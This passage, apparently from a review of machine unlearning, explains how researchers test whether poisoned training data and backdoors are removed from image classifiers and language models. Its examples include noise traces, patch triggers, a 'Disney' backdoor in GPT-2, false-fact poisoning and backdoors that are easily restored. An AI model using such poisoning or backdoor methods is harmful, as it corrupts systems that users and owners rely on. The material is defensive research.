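### The Gaussian test

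The fourth kind of poison is harmless by design. It leaves a trace that the researchers can measure because they know exactly what they added:

1. Choose some training images, add random, normally distributed noise $\xi$ to the pixels of each, and keep a record of the noise.
2. Train the model on the full dataset, including the noisy images.
3. Run the unlearning method with the noisy images as the forget set.
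4. For the clean original of each noisy image, compute the input gradient $g$, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly.
5. Compute the correlation score

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\sigma\,\|g\|}$$

and average it over all the noisy images.

Here $\langle g,\xi\rangle$ is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two vectors, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose an image has four pixels, with $\xi = (2,-1,0,3)$, $g = (-1,0,2,-2)$ and $\sigma = 2$. Then $\langle g,\xi\rangle = -8$ and the length of $g$ is 3, so $I = -8/6 \approx -1.33$.

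One such score is weak evidence, because if the noise has never influenced the model, $I$ follows a standard normal distribution, in which values beyond ±1.33 are common. But the average of 750 scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{750} \approx 0.037$, so exact unlearning should give an average very close to zero.

Training on a noisy image lowers the loss there, so the loss tends to fall along the path from the clean image to the noisy one. The gradient points towards higher loss, so its correlation with the noise is negative. With 750 noisy images, the average correlation was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after further training with noise, more than nine and six standard deviations from zero, respectively. The further training therefore removed about a third of the correlation. For comparison, the average for new noise that was not used in training was 0.013.

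The trace in each image is tiny compared with the score of about 55 that a CIFAR-10 image would get if the gradient lined up perfectly with the noise. Averaging over hundreds of images makes the trace detectable. The test takes about half a minute on the classifier, while more sensitive membership attacks can require hundreds of extra training runs.

The scores can also be used for a membership attack, which is an attempt to distinguish the noise used in training from new noise. The next table uses a threshold at which the attack wrongly flags 1% of new noise samples. After exact unlearning, it should also flag 1% of the samples used in training.

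| Method | Test accuracy | Training noise recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 2.8% |
| Exact retraining | 89.9% | 1% |
| Further training, all layers | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Further training, last three layers | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Further training with noise | 87.3% | 1.5% |

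For GPT-2, the researchers added the noise to the numerical representations of the words. They poisoned 2.5% of the reviews and set the attack's threshold so that it flagged 10% of new noise. At that threshold, the attack flagged 14.3% of the training noise. Further training with noise lowered this to 11.0%, but accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model.

An average far from zero shows that the model still depends on the noise, so the method did not achieve exact unlearning. It doesn't show that a harmful behaviour survives, since this poison causes none. Some of the dependence may also come from the repair itself, because gradient ascent uses the noisy samples and can introduce a new correlation with the noise.

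An average near zero doesn't prove that the influence is gone, because the remaining correlation may be too weak to detect, or the influence may take a form that the input gradient doesn't show. A method that removes the influence of this noise may still fail on other kinds of poison. Further training with noise and retraining the last three layers both reduced the Gaussian trace in a GPT-2 classifier, but neither removed the "Disney" backdoor from the version that writes its answer as text.

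The test evaluates an unlearning method and doesn't show whether the effect of a particular attack has been removed. Owners can run it on their own model only if they added noisy samples to the training data before training.

### Why poison is hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested two explanations for these failures. One is that poison moves the model farther than ordinary data does, so a repair with limited compute can't move it all the way back. They trained a logistic regression on image features from a ResNet-18, then retrained it without 384 poisoned samples. Its weights moved much farther than when they retrained it without 384 random clean samples.

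The other explanation is that poison moves the model in directions that clean data can't correct. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the second input is zero in every clean sample. Poison has raised the second weight from 0 to 3. Further training on clean data produces no gradient for that weight, so it stays at 3.

To test this, the researchers ran a linear regression on 10,000 synthetic samples with 1,000 features, of which 50 carried almost all the information. Training on clean data moved the model in a direction almost at right angles to the one needed to undo the poison. They conclude that a repair has to use the poisoned samples as well as clean data.

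Both experiments used models with a single best solution, which makes distances and directions easy to define. The results make the explanations plausible for deep networks but don't establish them.

### When gradient ascent goes wrong

Gradient ascent does use the poisoned samples, but it can also erase what they have in common with the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this in a variant of logistic regression. Suppose a feature always points to the correct label, and a share $q$ of the training samples contain it. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weight $w$ for this feature satisfies

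$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{q}{\lambda}$$

Retraining replaces $q$ with $q_R$, the feature's share of the retain set. Combining gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set instead replaces $q$ with $q_R - q_F$, where $q_F$ is the feature's share of the forget set.

For example, an owner wants to remove 1,000 of 10,000 samples. The feature occurs in 50 of those samples and 1,950 of the remaining 9,000, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

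| Model | Value used for $q$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.200 | 0.85 |
| Retrained | 0.217 | 0.89 |
| Ascent with descent | 0.167 | 0.77 |

Ascent with descent lowers the weight that retraining raises. Every step moves the weight further from its retrained value, so stopping early doesn't help, and the owner would do better to leave the model unchanged.

A trigger that occurs only in the forget set is an easier case. If all 1,000 samples to be removed contain it, the same formula gives an original weight of 0.57 and a retrained weight of 0. Ascent first moves the weight toward 0, but then continues past it. With $q_R - q_F = -1$ the equation has no solution, so the weight keeps falling until the owner stops the ascent.

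Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks by comparing the predictions of 100 repaired models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. When they removed only ten random images, some runs appeared to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Choosing these after comparing the results with retrained models gives a false impression of success.

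The damage can also be permanent. In a toy classifier, four identical samples lie at one point and the owner wants to remove two. Gradient ascent on those two cancels the effect of the two that should stay, which moves the best decision boundary to a place where the model misclassifies the two remaining samples. Further training on the retain set may not move the boundary back, because its new position is a local minimum of the loss.

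### Visible triggers and hidden traces

Backdoors with a visible trigger have been much easier to suppress. For *MUBox*, Li and colleagues put a small patch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the total, and labelled them as class zero. They then gave each unlearning method all the poisoned images. Most methods reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept the model accurate. The target was about 10%, the share of test images that really belong to class zero.

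Two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition were among the most effective methods when the researchers swapped labels between pairs of classes, but they failed against the patch. One left an attack success rate of 35%, and the other also left a high rate. With swapped labels, several other methods restored accuracy on test images but still gave many of the poisoned images their false labels.

These repairs took little computing time. In a separate test in which the methods were used to delete 1,000 ordinary images, dampening took 0.8% as long as retraining and Scrub took 3%. But dampening cut accuracy from 93% to 50% when those images came from all the classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that dampening failed against their poison at every setting they tried. They attribute the difference from earlier successes to the stronger attacks they used.

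A backdoor can also be easy to restore even when the attack success rate is low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited the last layer of a ResNet-18 using only a tenth of the poisoned images, which lowered the attack success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% for three triggers. Retraining on the remaining data left it at 76% or more. They then trained the edited model for one step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images, and the rate rose to between 76% and 100%. The same step left the rate at 1–2% in a model that had never had the backdoor. The edit had blocked the trigger's effect on the output, but the earlier layers still responded to it. The owner of such a model could therefore restore the backdoor by training on data that contains a few missed poisoned samples.

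Backdoor effects can survive unlearning in diffusion models too, according to *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* (2025). Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) show in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* that attackers can also abuse deletion requests.

### Partial repairs at low cost

Approximate unlearning can still undo much of the harm from some attacks. In the indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisoned images, further training on the retain set recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy with 2% of the original compute, and 87% with 10%. Pawelczyk and colleagues see some signs that unlearning could remove poison efficiently without retraining, but don't yet consider the methods "ready for prime time".

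A method can also do better if it limits how strongly it trains against the forget set. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people. They then applied unlearning to the passages and checked whether the models gave the correct facts again. Gradient ascent made the models forget the false facts but did not restore the true ones. Negative preference optimisation, which weakens its updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely, restored the original knowledge in most cases without being given the correct facts. It worked less well when the model had already been unsure of a fact before the poisoning, or when the passages mixed false facts with unrelated text.

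More training may also help. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each image had influenced a classifier and grouped the images into forget sets of 1,000. More influential sets took longer to unlearn, but further training on the retain set brought the model within 5% of a retrained one on several measures, including the Gaussian test.

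They also checked the loss along a straight line between the parameters of the model and those of the retrained model, before and after the repair. Before the repair, the loss rose to a peak along this line. Afterwards, the peak was about as high as the one between two separately retrained models, so by this measure the repair had succeeded.

These forget sets consisted of ordinary images, not samples an attacker had designed to influence the model. The researchers also used retrained models to decide when the repair was close enough. An owner who can't retrain has no such reference and would have to guess how much additional training the repair needs.
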